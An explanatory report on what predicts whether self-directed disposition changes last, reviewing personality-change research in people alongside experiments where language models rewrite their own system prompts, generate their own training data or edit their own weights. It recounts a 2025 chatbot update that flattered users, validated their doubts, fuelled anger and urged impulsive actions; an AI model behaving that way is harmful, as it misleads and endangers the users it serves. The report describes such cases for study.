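# What predicts whether an agent's self-directed changes to its own dispositions last

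## What does it mean for an agent to change its own dispositions, and for the change to last?

Self-directed change is change that an agent makes to its own dispositions, which are its tendencies to think, feel or act in certain ways across many situations. Psychologists study it in people who set out to become calmer, more organised or more sociable. Computer scientists have begun to study something similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can now rewrite the instructions they run on and write the text that later versions learn from. The main findings about people are fairly settled. Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, describe personality as relatively stable across life but malleable. They add that many people want to change their personality and that the changes are often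 modest.

Two examples will help explain the terms, a shy student who wants to become outgoing and a chatbot that flatters its users and is meant to become candid. The chatbot has a real counterpart. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

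### Disposition, trait and state

Fragility is the standard philosophical example of a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if struck. A single act is therefore poor evidence of a disposition. A student who stays silent at one party may be tired rather than shy, and a chatbot that praises one essay may have received a good essay rather than be prone to flattery.

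A trait is a fairly stable disposition that describes how someone is in general. A state has the same content but covers a shorter period, such as how outgoing someone is this evening. The length of that period varies widely across studies. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a daily diary study, lists earlier work in which a "state" covered the current moment, the last few hours, the past day or the past week.

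A person's states vary a great deal. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18 to 33% of the variation in momentary personality states. The rest is variation within people, and extraversion varies the most. So the shy student already has outgoing hours, and she can't conclude much from one outgoing week. According to whole trait theory, an influential view, a trait is the distribution of a person's states. Becoming more outgoing then means moving the centre of that distribution, and theories differ on how repeated states bring this about.

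In experiments on models, "trait" means only a tendency that researchers install and then measure, whether or not it is stable. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next because the program usually picks its words partly at random, so researchers average over many questions before they call a model flattering or candid.

### Wanting, producing and keeping

Wanting a change, producing it and keeping it are three different things that people easily confuse. Hennecke, Bleidorn and colleagues (2014) make a similar distinction in *A three-part framework for self-regulated personality development across adulthood*. In their theory, a person must want the change, consider it feasible and be able to carry it out, and repeat the new behaviour until it is habitual. They suggest that trait changes in adulthood tend to be small to medium because all three conditions may have to hold at once.

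The three don't always occur together. The student can want to be outgoing for years and never start a conversation. She can make herself be outgoing for an evening and be silent again by the weekend. She might also acquire and keep the trait without having wanted it, if she takes a sales job for the money and talks to strangers all day.

"Wanting" is an awkward word for a model, so here it refers to the target a model writes down when nobody assigns one, which an experiment can record. Producing a change means altering the model's instructions or weights, and keeping it means that the new behaviour is still there afterwards. Developers who change a model from the outside face the same gaps between wanting, producing and keeping a change. When OpenAI released the flattering update, its published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its training had produced the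 opposite.

### What fixes a model's behaviour

A language model takes a text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same during ordinary use. The prompt is the model's input text, which includes the user's message and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation.

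A developer who wants a candid chatbot can therefore change the instructions or change the weights. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after its chatbot had become too flattering. Late on a Sunday it edited the system prompt, which quickly softened the flattery. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison compared the prompts from before and after the edit and found that the old one told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI traced the flattery mainly to training, where a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

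In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large pretrained model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with a jumble of dates and web clutter. A model with further training gave the name and the two terms of office, then stopped.

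That further training is fine-tuning, and two kinds of it matter most here.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with model answers and adjusts the weights so that each token of those answers becomes more probable. To make the chatbot candid, one would show it users with weak business plans and replies that point out the weaknesses.
- In preference training, the developer supplies two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The adjustment makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Here the pair might be a frank reply and a gushing one.

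*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer. The older way to use such preference data is to train a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. It widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer relative to a frozen copy of the model, and a setting called β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning works token by token towards a given text, whereas preference training works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

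### Four tests of persistence

A change persists if it remains after the effort or training that produced it has stopped. This definition is too vague to settle a dispute, because a change can survive one kind of challenge but not another. Four tests make the definition more exact.

| Test | What happens | The shy student | The flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without upkeep | The effort, coaching or instruction stops, and someone measures again later | Her confidence course ended six months ago | The operator has deleted the instruction to be candid |
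| A new setting | The situation differs from those in which the change took hold | She practised in a debating club and is now at a wedding | Its training examples were about essays, and a user brings a business plan |
| Pressure to revert | Something pushes towards the old behaviour | Old friends treat her as the quiet one | A user gets angry at criticism and demands praise |
| Further learning | The agent goes on to learn other things | A new job rewards quiet, solitary work | The developer trains it on new data for another purpose |

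Suppose the student still speaks up at her debating club a year after the course, but says nothing at the wedding. Her change has lasted over time but hasn't carried over to a new setting, and a researcher who visited only the club would never know. Or suppose that a coach sends her a message every morning, and that she talks to people everywhere until the messages stop, then goes quiet. In that case her change carries over to new settings but depends on the coach's support.

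The chatbot with a candid system prompt resembles the student with the coach. It may criticise poems, tax plans and recipes that the prompt never mentions, then flatter again in the first conversation after the operator removes the prompt. Fine-tuning for candour would keep it candid without the prompt. A model file left untouched for ten years will give the same probabilities as when it was saved, so for a model, "time without upkeep" mostly means time without instructions. Further learning is the more serious threat to a lasting change. The GPT-4o episode comes close to a real failure of this kind, because earlier training had limited flattery and a later update weakened that limit.

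The candid prompt changes the chatbot's disposition to flatter if "the model" means the weights and prompt together, but only masks it if "the model" means the weights alone. Philosophers have argued over a similar case, in which a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material and so will not break when struck. On the common view, the glass is as fragile as before and the packing only masks its fragility. Others reply that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without its packing. Much of the disagreement is about whether a disposition belongs to the object alone or to the object in its surroundings. The rest of this report does not depend on settling this, because the tests give the same results on either reading, provided that one states what was in place at the time of measurement.

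### Three routes by which a model can shape itself

Self-direction comes in degrees. An agent may do all or very little of the work of choosing the target, making the change, judging the result and deciding when to stop. People who join a trial of personality change usually pick the trait themselves and leave much of the method to the researchers. With models, the researchers mostly pick the trait and leave much of the method to the model.

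**Rewriting the system prompt** is the most self-directed route so far. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and tools for changing it. Each model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. One version of the instructions set no goal, a second told the model to make itself happier, and a third told it to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. Stroganov built the loop and capped most runs at 20 rounds, but the model set its own standard and graded its own work. The weights did not change, so everything the model achieved depended on the new prompt staying in place.

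**Writing the training data.** A model produces text, and a developer trains that model or its successor on it. Each such round is one cycle. The model writes much of the training text but rarely chooses which trait to train. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) themselves chose seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and gloom about Nvidia's share price. They trained each trait into a model with a small set of examples, then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave the model a larger role, though they still chose the characters. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sycophantic one and a candid one that tells hard truths, and used a second model to demonstrate the character. The model in training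 then wrote 12,000 transcripts, some of them reflections on its character and others conversations with itself, and was trained on those.

**Selecting which outputs to train on** is usually done by rejection sampling, which Lambert sets out step by step. The model writes several answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 or more. A reward model scores them, the developer keeps the best, and supervised fine-tuning on those makes similar answers more likely. If a separate reward model does the scoring, the model under training has very little control over the change. It has more when it ranks its own answers. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, described such a procedure in an interview that Lambert quotes. She constructs the traits, and Claude writes relevant questions, answers them and ranks the answers by how well they fit. This combines selection with writing the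 data, and again a person has set the target. Selection without training doesn't change the model's dispositions. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the program shows the user the highest-scoring answer but leaves the weights the same, so the improvement lasts only while the program keeps selecting answers.

A fourth route may be for a model to edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights inspect and overwrite them directly, with no training step. One of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. The researchers measured accuracy and the repair of a damaged copy, but not traits such as candour.

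Researchers choose the trait in most of these experiments, so the evidence from models is mainly about producing and keeping a change. It is much less useful for judging whether it matters that the agent chose the change itself.

### Effect size and follow-up

Studies of people report change on questionnaires with different scales, so psychologists convert the results into a common unit. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread:

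d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

Comparisons between two groups work the same way, with one group's average in place of the "before" average. If a group's average outgoingness rises from 3.0 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, then d is 0.5. If scores are bell-shaped, the average participant would now stand above about 69% of the original group instead of 50%. By rough convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though an effect of 0.2 may still matter to the person who experiences it.

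Model experiments often measure change differently. Roe and colleagues had another model score each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait, and they counted a trait as amplified only if its score in a later cycle was at least 15 points above its starting level. Converting these points into d requires knowing how widely the scores spread, so a 15-point rise in a model cannot be compared with a d of 0.5 in a group of students.

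A follow-up is a measurement taken some time after an intervention has ended. Without one, a trial of a ten-week course can show that participants changed by the tenth week, but not whether the change lasted. The follow-up should use the same measure as the earlier measurements. A comparison group that did not take the course also helps, because people who sign up to become more outgoing may already be becoming more outgoing without it.

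## Do people who set out to change their personality succeed, and does the change last?

Psychologists usually sort people's wishes to change by the Big Five, the standard list of broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). In *You can't always get what you want*, Lücke, Quintus and colleagues summarize earlier findings that most people want more of these traits, and that the lower people rate themselves on a trait, the more of it they want. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because nearly all the evidence comes from self-reports by the people who wanted to change.

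### People left to themselves

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth*, in which Hudson, Fraley and colleagues (2020) pooled 12 studies from their own laboratories, with 2,238 participants. Participants said how much they wanted to change each trait and repeatedly rated their own traits. On all five traits, people with strong goals grew more than people with average goals. Over 16 weeks, the extra growth was about 0.16 standard deviations for extraversion and emotional stability, and about 0.05 for agreeableness and openness. These differences are small. If extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a five-point scale, a shy student with a strong wish to change would finish about a tenth of a point ahead of an equally shy classmate with an average wish to change.

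In *From Desire to Development?*, Baranski and colleagues (2020) found that wanting to change a trait mostly did not predict changing it. They asked people about their traits and the changes they wanted, did not intervene, and measured the traits again after a year in an internet sample and after six months in a college sample. Where wanting a change did predict change, it was sometimes in the opposite direction, and people who wanted to become more extraverted, agreeable or conscientious later scored lower on those traits. Participants also believed they had changed more than their own before-and-after ratings showed.

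Lücke and colleagues found something similar over a longer period. They followed 382 adults for two years and measured their traits four times, and 327 stayed to the end. The strength of people's goals had no consistent relation to how their traits changed, even though the sample was large enough to detect fairly weak associations.

Frequent measurement may explain why a wish to change mattered over four months but not over a year, a possibility Lücke and colleagues raise. A weekly questionnaire about a trait people hope to change also reminds them of that goal, so it may have worked as a mild intervention. Some participants probably had more help than that, because the pool took in all the suitable data from the researchers' laboratories up to May 2019. That should include the coaching experiments in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) and the weekly challenges in *You Have to Follow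 Through* (2018). Differences between the samples are a weaker explanation and can't be the whole one, because Baranski and colleagues studied college students, as did several of the encouraging studies.

Weekly questions also invite demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think a study calls for. A student who tells researchers in September that she wants to be more outgoing, and then rates her outgoingness every Friday, can tell which ratings would look like success. A year later she may not remember what she said, so the apparent growth could disappear. The growth could also have been real but faded before anyone measured again. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure people weekly for a term, stop, and measure them again after a year. So far, wanting to change is associated with a little growth over a few months, but researchers who waited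 longer mostly couldn't find it.

### Therapy and coaching

People who get help report larger changes. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies that tracked trait scores during an intervention, mostly psychotherapy. Scores changed by about d = 0.37 over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. Patients with anxiety disorders changed the most and patients in treatment for substance use the least, while the type of therapy made little difference. In an essay on the review, Roberts adds that most of the change came in the first month of therapy and that it levelled off after three months. That is much faster than theories of personality would predict.

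This shows that trait scores can change, but it is only indirect evidence about self-directed change. Patients usually go to therapy to stop feeling anxious or depressed, and few of the studies focused on personality. Depression also affects how people answer a personality questionnaire, so a patient's neuroticism score may fall when her mood lifts, even if the trait has barely changed. Roberts considers this objection but tentatively concludes that therapy changes traits and not only temporary states, because treated groups changed more than control groups, people who were not patients also changed, and the changes did not fade.

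A trial of a smartphone app called PEACH (for "personality coach") comes closer to the question because its participants chose which trait to change. The trial, reported in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger and colleagues, 2021), offered 1,523 adults three months of coaching. A chatbot talked with them daily, gave them feedback and encouraged them to practise new behaviour. People who wanted to increase a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and people who wanted to decrease one reported a decrease of d = 0.58. Participants with the app also reported more change than a waitlist group, who got it a month later.

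Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, reanalysed the trial using the 552 participants who had filled in the questionnaire at the end of the three months, little more than a third of those who started. If people who weren't changing were more likely to drop out, the averages overstate the app's effect. The reanalysis also found that the changes were narrow. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported being much more sociable, but no more assertive or energetic. Those who worked on conscientiousness reported being more organised and productive, but no more responsible. The shy student might be happy just to be more sociable, though that is less than a change in extraversion as a whole.

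In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) tested an in-person course of eight weekly two-hour sessions, held in groups of 5 to 12. The first half covered stress and emotions, and the second covered interactions with other people. Participants also had daily tasks between sessions. Among the 165 people analysed, aged 19 to 78, questionnaire scores had risen by the end of the course by roughly 0.65 standard deviations for emotional stability and 0.3 for extraversion. Earlier interventions, most of them delivered by app or email, had averaged gains of 0.33 and 0.38, respectively. Older participants changed as much as younger ones.

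Extraversion scores rose about twice as much in the first half of the course as in the second (0.16 points against 0.07), even though the sessions on social skills came in the second half. Perhaps meeting the same group every week was enough to make people more outgoing, or perhaps people who had signed up for such a course soon began to describe themselves differently.

Küchler and colleagues also asked participants each week how stressed or relaxed, and how shy or talkative, they had been. Both ratings improved. Participants whose weekly calm rose most also gained most in trait emotional stability, which fits the idea that repeated states build a trait. The researchers found no such link for extraversion. The link for emotional stability is limited evidence because both measures are self-ratings over the same eight weeks, so it doesn't show that the states changed first.

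### Can participants judge their own change?

A typical questionnaire item in the Küchler study reads "I am someone who is relaxed and handles stress well." After a course, an honest person may agree more strongly for reasons that have little to do with how she handles stress. She has spent weeks noticing her calm moments, so they come to mind easily. She has put in effort and paid a fee of up to 80 euros, and would like the course to have been worthwhile. She also knows what the researchers hope to find. Even thinking about oneself can change the answers. In an experiment in Küchler (2025), *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development*, people who compared themselves with some standard then described their traits differently, whichever type of standard they used.

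Reaction times are harder to control than questionnaire answers. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and a computer measures whether they are quicker to pair a word such as "calm" with themselves than with others. Küchler and colleagues gave this test alongside their questionnaires. Emotional stability, which had risen most on the questionnaires, did not rise on the test, and extraversion rose a little. Participants may well have become calmer, since the test has critics and automatic associations may need longer to change, but their own reports are the only evidence that they did.

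PEACH also asked participants' friends and relatives to rate them. For traits participants wanted to increase, these observers reported an increase of d = 0.35, about two-thirds of what participants reported. For traits participants wanted to decrease, the observers' figure was 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Olaru and colleagues looked at the three most popular goals separately and found that observer changes were generally small and not significant. These ratings are hard to interpret. A friend can miss a real change, especially in worry, which is largely hard for others to see, and a friend who knows what the participant is working on may see a change that isn't there.

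Comparison groups can settle more, provided that their members expect as much as everyone else. Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, ran three online studies with 2,094 people in all. In the first two, some participants worked on improving themselves and others on accepting themselves as they were. Over three months, both groups came to rate their personality as closer to their ideal. The second study also had a waitlist, and the people on it changed about as much without doing any exercises. These are the average scores from that study, at the start and after three months:

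| Group | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 2.78 → 2.90 | 3.40 → 3.53 | 3.25 → 3.06 |
| Self-acceptance | 2.84 → 2.95 | 3.37 → 3.47 | 3.22 → 3.07 |
| Waitlist | 2.80 → 2.89 | 3.39 → 3.50 | 3.33 → 3.20 |

Both methods would look successful without the last row. After a third study that compared different kinds of control group, Krämer and colleagues suspect that recruitment was partly responsible. An invitation to a personality-change programme may attract people who are already about to change, and it tells everyone, including those on the waitlist, what to expect. People may also sign up at a low point, and their scores would then tend to recover with or without a programme.

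*Can personality be deliberately changed?* describes a larger trial with a stricter comparison. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,434 adults to spend eight weeks training a character strength of their choice online, do a placebo activity, or join a waitlist. The waitlist accounts for change that happens while people only wait, and the placebo group also accounts for change that comes from having something to do and expecting it to help.

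Compared with the waitlist, the people in training reported gains in their chosen strength as a general trait, more extraversion and agreeableness, and less neuroticism. The placebo group reported similar changes in all of these traits. The researchers conclude that some of the effects may come from taking part in a structured activity, whatever its content. People who knew the participants saw no difference between the groups in how the strengths changed as traits.

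Training's one advantage was that it raised states of the chosen strength more than the placebo or the waitlist did. The researchers tested for short-term and long-term effects, but trait gains were similar with the placebo, so a lasting gain would not show that the training itself caused it.

This doesn't fit well with whole trait theory, which implies that the group whose states rose most should also have gained most on the trait. Perhaps eight weeks is too short for new states to alter the general pattern. Or trait questionnaires may measure how people see themselves more than what they do from day to day.

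A placebo effect can still be a real change. Two months of structured attention to oneself, with some hope of improvement, might make people slightly more outgoing. The informants' ratings are only weak evidence against a real change here, because informants miss things and the finding concerns only the chosen strengths. The trial also weakens one of Roberts's arguments, that placebo effects were not a concern in the non-clinical studies because the participants were not in distress. People came to this trial to build a strength rather than to treat a disorder, and the placebo still changed their scores.

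### How long the changes last

The longest follow-ups come from studies of therapy. Roberts reports that the personality changes lasted for well over a year after treatment and showed no sign of fading, although most of those patients had not set out to change a trait. In the PEACH trial, the changes that participants and observers had reported were still there three months after the coaching ended. By then the waitlist group had also received the coaching app, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

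Küchler and colleagues measured their participants again after 3 and 12 months. The average questionnaire scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Trait and age group | Before | End of course | 3 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, younger adults | 2.86 | 3.22 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Emotional stability, older adults | 2.85 | 3.28 | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| Extraversion, younger adults | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
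| Extraversion, older adults | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 3.29 |

The gain in emotional stability lasted the full year, but most of the gain in extraversion faded. After 12 months, both age groups were only 0.08 points above their starting level in extraversion, so the younger adults had kept about a third of their gain and the older adults half. Küchler and colleagues call the changes "largely robust", which fits emotional stability but overstates the result for extraversion. On the Implicit Association Test, however, the small gain in extraversion persisted, and grew among older adults, while emotional stability still showed no credible change. Neither trait showed a clear, lasting gain on both measures.

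Only 100 of the 165 participants answered at 12 months, though they did not differ significantly from those who had dropped out. The follow-up had no comparison group. The scores don't show whether people were still doing the exercises, so the follow-up is only a rough test of whether the change lasts without continued practice. It also doesn't show whether the new calm extends to unfamiliar settings.

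Researchers in the field largely accept these criticisms. The review *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include people who ran the PEACH and waitlist studies, sets three priorities for future trials: active control groups, informant and behavioural measures alongside self-report, and long-term follow-ups. It also proposes that interventions target skills and flexible behaviour as well as trait levels. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions*, a recent preprint, describes the effects of existing interventions as small and varied.

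When people deliberately try to change a trait, there is evidence that the change lasts for three months, with some support from observers. For emotional stability, there is evidence that it lasts for a year, but only from participants' own reports.

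## Does wanting to change matter, or only acting differently?

People who want to change a trait often do something about it. If a student wishes she were more outgoing, starts accepting invitations and then becomes more extraverted, either the wish or the socializing could have caused the change. To separate the two, researchers have to record what people do as well as what they want. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson and colleagues recorded both for 377 psychology students at two American universities over a 15-week semester.

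### Accepting a challenge and completing it

Students first chose which of the Big Five traits to work on. They chose two on average, most often emotional stability (60% of students) and extraversion (53%). Each week they rated their own traits on a 60-item questionnaire, then accepted one to four "challenges" from a website. The researchers had prepared 50 challenges for each trait from suggestions by 11 personality psychologists. An easy extraversion challenge was to say hello to a cashier, and a hard one was to organise an outing and invite friends. People can't just decide to stop feeling anxious, so the challenges for emotional stability were less direct and included exercise, meditation and keeping a journal.

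A week later, the students reported how often they had done each challenge, from not at all to every day, so the researchers could count accepted and completed challenges separately. On average, students accepted 2.4 challenges a week and did 79% of them at least once.

Hudson and colleagues then fitted a growth model, an equation that estimates how quickly a trait rises or falls and in which students it rises fastest. For extraversion, leaving out the controls for a student's starting level, the equation was:

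extraversion = b0 + b1·month + b2·completed + b3·(month × completed) + b4·accepted + b5·(month × accepted) + b6·chosen + b7·(month × chosen) + U + ε

"Completed" and "accepted" are a student's totals for extraversion challenges over the whole semester, measured in standard deviations from the sample average. "Chosen" is 1 if the student picked extraversion to work on and 0 if not. U accounts for lasting differences in extraversion between students, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained in a given week. The terms multiplied by "month" describe growth in extraversion. If b3 is 0.04 and two students accepted the same number of challenges, the one who completed one standard deviation more grew by an extra 0.04 standard deviations a month.

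These were the estimates for each trait, in standard deviations per month. An asterisk marks those whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Source of extra growth | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing more challenges (b3) | 0.04* | 0.03 | 0.04* | 0.04* | −0.03* |
| Accepting more challenges (b5) | −0.03* | −0.05* | −0.03* | −0.02* | 0.02 |
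| Choosing to work on the trait (b7) | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.06* |

Students who completed more challenges grew more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. With completed challenges taken into account, choosing a trait to work on made no clear difference, except that students who chose openness declined in it. Completing more openness challenges also went with a slight decline in openness.

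To see what the numbers mean, imagine two students of average extraversion who both choose to work on it. Each accepts one extraversion challenge a week, 15 in all. One student does hers twice a week on average, which makes 30 completions, and the other never does hers. The average student in the study accepted 5.6 extraversion challenges and completed 8.5 (the same challenge could count several times), with standard deviations of 9.0 and 12.9. The equation then gives these monthly changes:

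| Term | Completes 30 | Completes none |
|---|---|---|
| General trend (b1) | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Chose extraversion (b7) | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Accepted 15 challenges (b5) | −0.032 | −0.032 |
| Challenges completed (b3) | +0.067 | −0.026 |
| Total per month | +0.035 | −0.058 |

Over 15 weeks, the student who acts gains about 0.12 standard deviations (0.08 points on the five-point questionnaire), while the student who only accepts loses about 0.20 (0.14 points). Both changes are small, and the figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

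The fall is less certain than the rise. Students who accepted many extraversion challenges nearly always completed many too (the two totals correlated at 0.90), so the estimate for someone who accepts 15 and completes none is based on few students. When the researchers left completed challenges out of the statistical model, accepting more challenges was, on average, unrelated to growth, so accepting them doesn't seem harmful in itself.

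Hudson and colleagues suggest two reasons why failing to follow through might backfire. A student who keeps failing to introduce herself to strangers may conclude that she is even shyer than she thought, and then her self-rating would fall even if her behaviour stayed the same. Or accepting the challenge may feel like progress and reduce her motivation to do more.

Harder challenges were not consistently associated with more growth than easy ones. Small acts may be enough for growth, but students who already scored higher on a trait tended to choose harder challenges for it. Most students may therefore have picked challenges that suited them.

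### Were these students already changing?

The main objection to the study is that nobody assigned students to complete many or few challenges. A shy student who happens to make a friend early in the semester might then find it easier to ask someone to coffee, and so complete more challenges. She might also rate herself as more outgoing because of the friendship, even if the challenges contributed nothing.

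The equation can't rule this out. It adjusts for how extraverted she was at the start, but not for whether she was already becoming more extraverted. It also uses totals for the whole semester, so a challenge she completed in week 14 helps "predict" growth she reported in week 3.

Completing extraversion challenges was associated with growth in extraversion and in no other trait, which counts against some versions of the objection. If a light workload or a good mood had led students both to complete more challenges and to rate themselves more favorably, their other scores should have risen too. The pattern was less clear for agreeableness challenges, which were also associated with growth in extraversion and conscientiousness. The extraversion result also doesn't rule out the case of the student with the new friend, since her friendship would affect extraversion in particular.

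Hudson and colleagues also argue that a placebo effect is unlikely, because everyone received the challenges and merely accepting them was not associated with growth. But they concede that students who saw themselves succeed might have wrongly concluded that their personality had changed. They propose randomly assigning students different numbers of goals, and comparing real challenges with placebo ones. The placebo group improved in the character-strengths trial, which gives some reason to worry that placebo challenges would produce gains too.

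Many students also dropped out or skipped weeks. Only 115 of the 377 supplied a fifteenth set of ratings, and the more conscientious students tended to supply more sets.

### From intention to action

Psychologists have much more evidence about single behaviours, such as exercising or taking medication, than about traits. People's intentions predict these behaviours fairly well. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behaviour across 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But this evidence has the same weakness as the challenge study, because people who intend to exercise may differ in many ways from people who don't.

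Ten years earlier, the same two psychologists had looked for experiments that avoid the problem. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) found 47 in which researchers had randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36 (reported in McDermott, 2016).

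The second figure is close to what the correlation predicts, though Sheeran and Webb present it as a sign of how much gets lost between intention and action. If a rise of one standard deviation in intention produces a rise of 0.53 standard deviations in behaviour, then a rise of 0.66 should produce 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35. So the experiments suggest that wanting to act matters, and that roughly half of any increase in wanting shows up in behaviour. Even that may be an overestimate, since a treatment that strengthens intentions may also teach skills or build confidence. McDermott says that a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau contrasts with these results.

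The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and then don't, whom researchers call "inclined abstainers", such as the student who accepts a challenge every week and never does it. According to Sheeran and Webb, the best predictor of follow-through is an intention that stays the same over time. Intentions based on a person's own beliefs also predict behaviour better than those based on social pressure. A wish that a student reports once in September may be gone by November, which could be one reason wishing to change predicted so little in the studies that measured change a year or two later.

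Some inclined abstainers forget. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else occupied their attention. Others remember but miss the chance to act, or have second thoughts when it comes.

If-then plans are meant to deal with these problems. "I want to be more outgoing" specifies a result but not when to act. An if-then plan adds a cue and a response, such as "If I get to a lecture early, I will ask the person next to me about the reading." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan creates a strong mental link between the cue and the response. Arriving early should then bring the response to mind, so the student doesn't have to remember her goal, look for an opportunity and decide what to say. The plan won't work if she always arrives late or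 has stopped caring about being outgoing.

Hudson and Fraley's *Volitional personality trait change* reports two 16-week randomised experiments on deliberate personality change. Jarrett's *You can change your personality at will* (2015) describes the first, in which half of the 135 students received a weekly prompt to list three ways of achieving the change they wanted. Many wrote something vague, such as "be more sociable". The students who received the prompts changed less in the desired direction than the others.

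In the second experiment, the researchers coached half of the 151 students to write down specific steps, such as calling a named friend to invite them to lunch, and to put plans in if-then form. The coached students changed more than the uncoached ones. Hudson and colleagues later wrote that the difference appeared in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

Chance decided who received coaching in the second experiment, so students who were already changing should have been about equally common in both halves, which meets the objection about them. The experiment also shows that help with acting can add something for people who already want to change. We can't tell whether the if-then form was what helped, because the coaching also made the steps more specific. Comparing the successful experiment with the failed one doesn't settle this, since they involved different students.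 The coached students also knew that they were getting help and rated their own personalities, although students in the second experiment also reported particular acts, which are easier to recall accurately than how talkative one has been.

If-then plans have been studied widely outside personality research, and their apparent benefit has shrunk as studies have accumulated. In 2006, a meta-analysis of 94 tests put the average effect at d = 0.65. In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published a meta-analysis of 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions* reports its average effect as d = 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and d = 0.27 for behaviour alone. At d = 0.27, the average person with a plan would do better than about 61% of people without one.

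Even these figures may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The researchers corrected for this in two ways. Trim-and-fill, a method that estimates which unsuccessful studies are missing and adds them back, left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35. A Bayesian method that combines different assumptions about how publication bias works reduced it to 0.15, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.22. So if-then plans probably help on average, but the benefit for behaviour may be slight.

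The 2024 analysis also found that plans worked better for people who rehearsed them and for people who were highly motivated to reach the goal. Planning therefore seems to help people act on a goal, especially when they already want to reach it.

### How repeated acts might become a trait

Asking a classmate about the reading is one outgoing act, and the student's disposition changes only if many such acts have a lasting combined effect. The usual theory is that states become traits. If people think, feel and behave differently for long enough, they learn the new pattern and it eventually becomes habitual. Some versions add that long-lasting changes in states may alter a person's biology. Psychologists first used the theory to explain how circumstances shape people without their trying, such as when a job that demands punctuality makes someone more conscientious. Hudson and colleagues apply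 it to people who set out to change themselves.

They also discuss a rival possibility, that wanting to be extraverted might work as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The wish itself might change how a person sees herself, and she might then become friendlier without deliberate effort. The challenge study favours the theory of repeated states, because choosing a trait was associated with growth only when students also did the challenges, but it can't settle the matter for the reasons already given.

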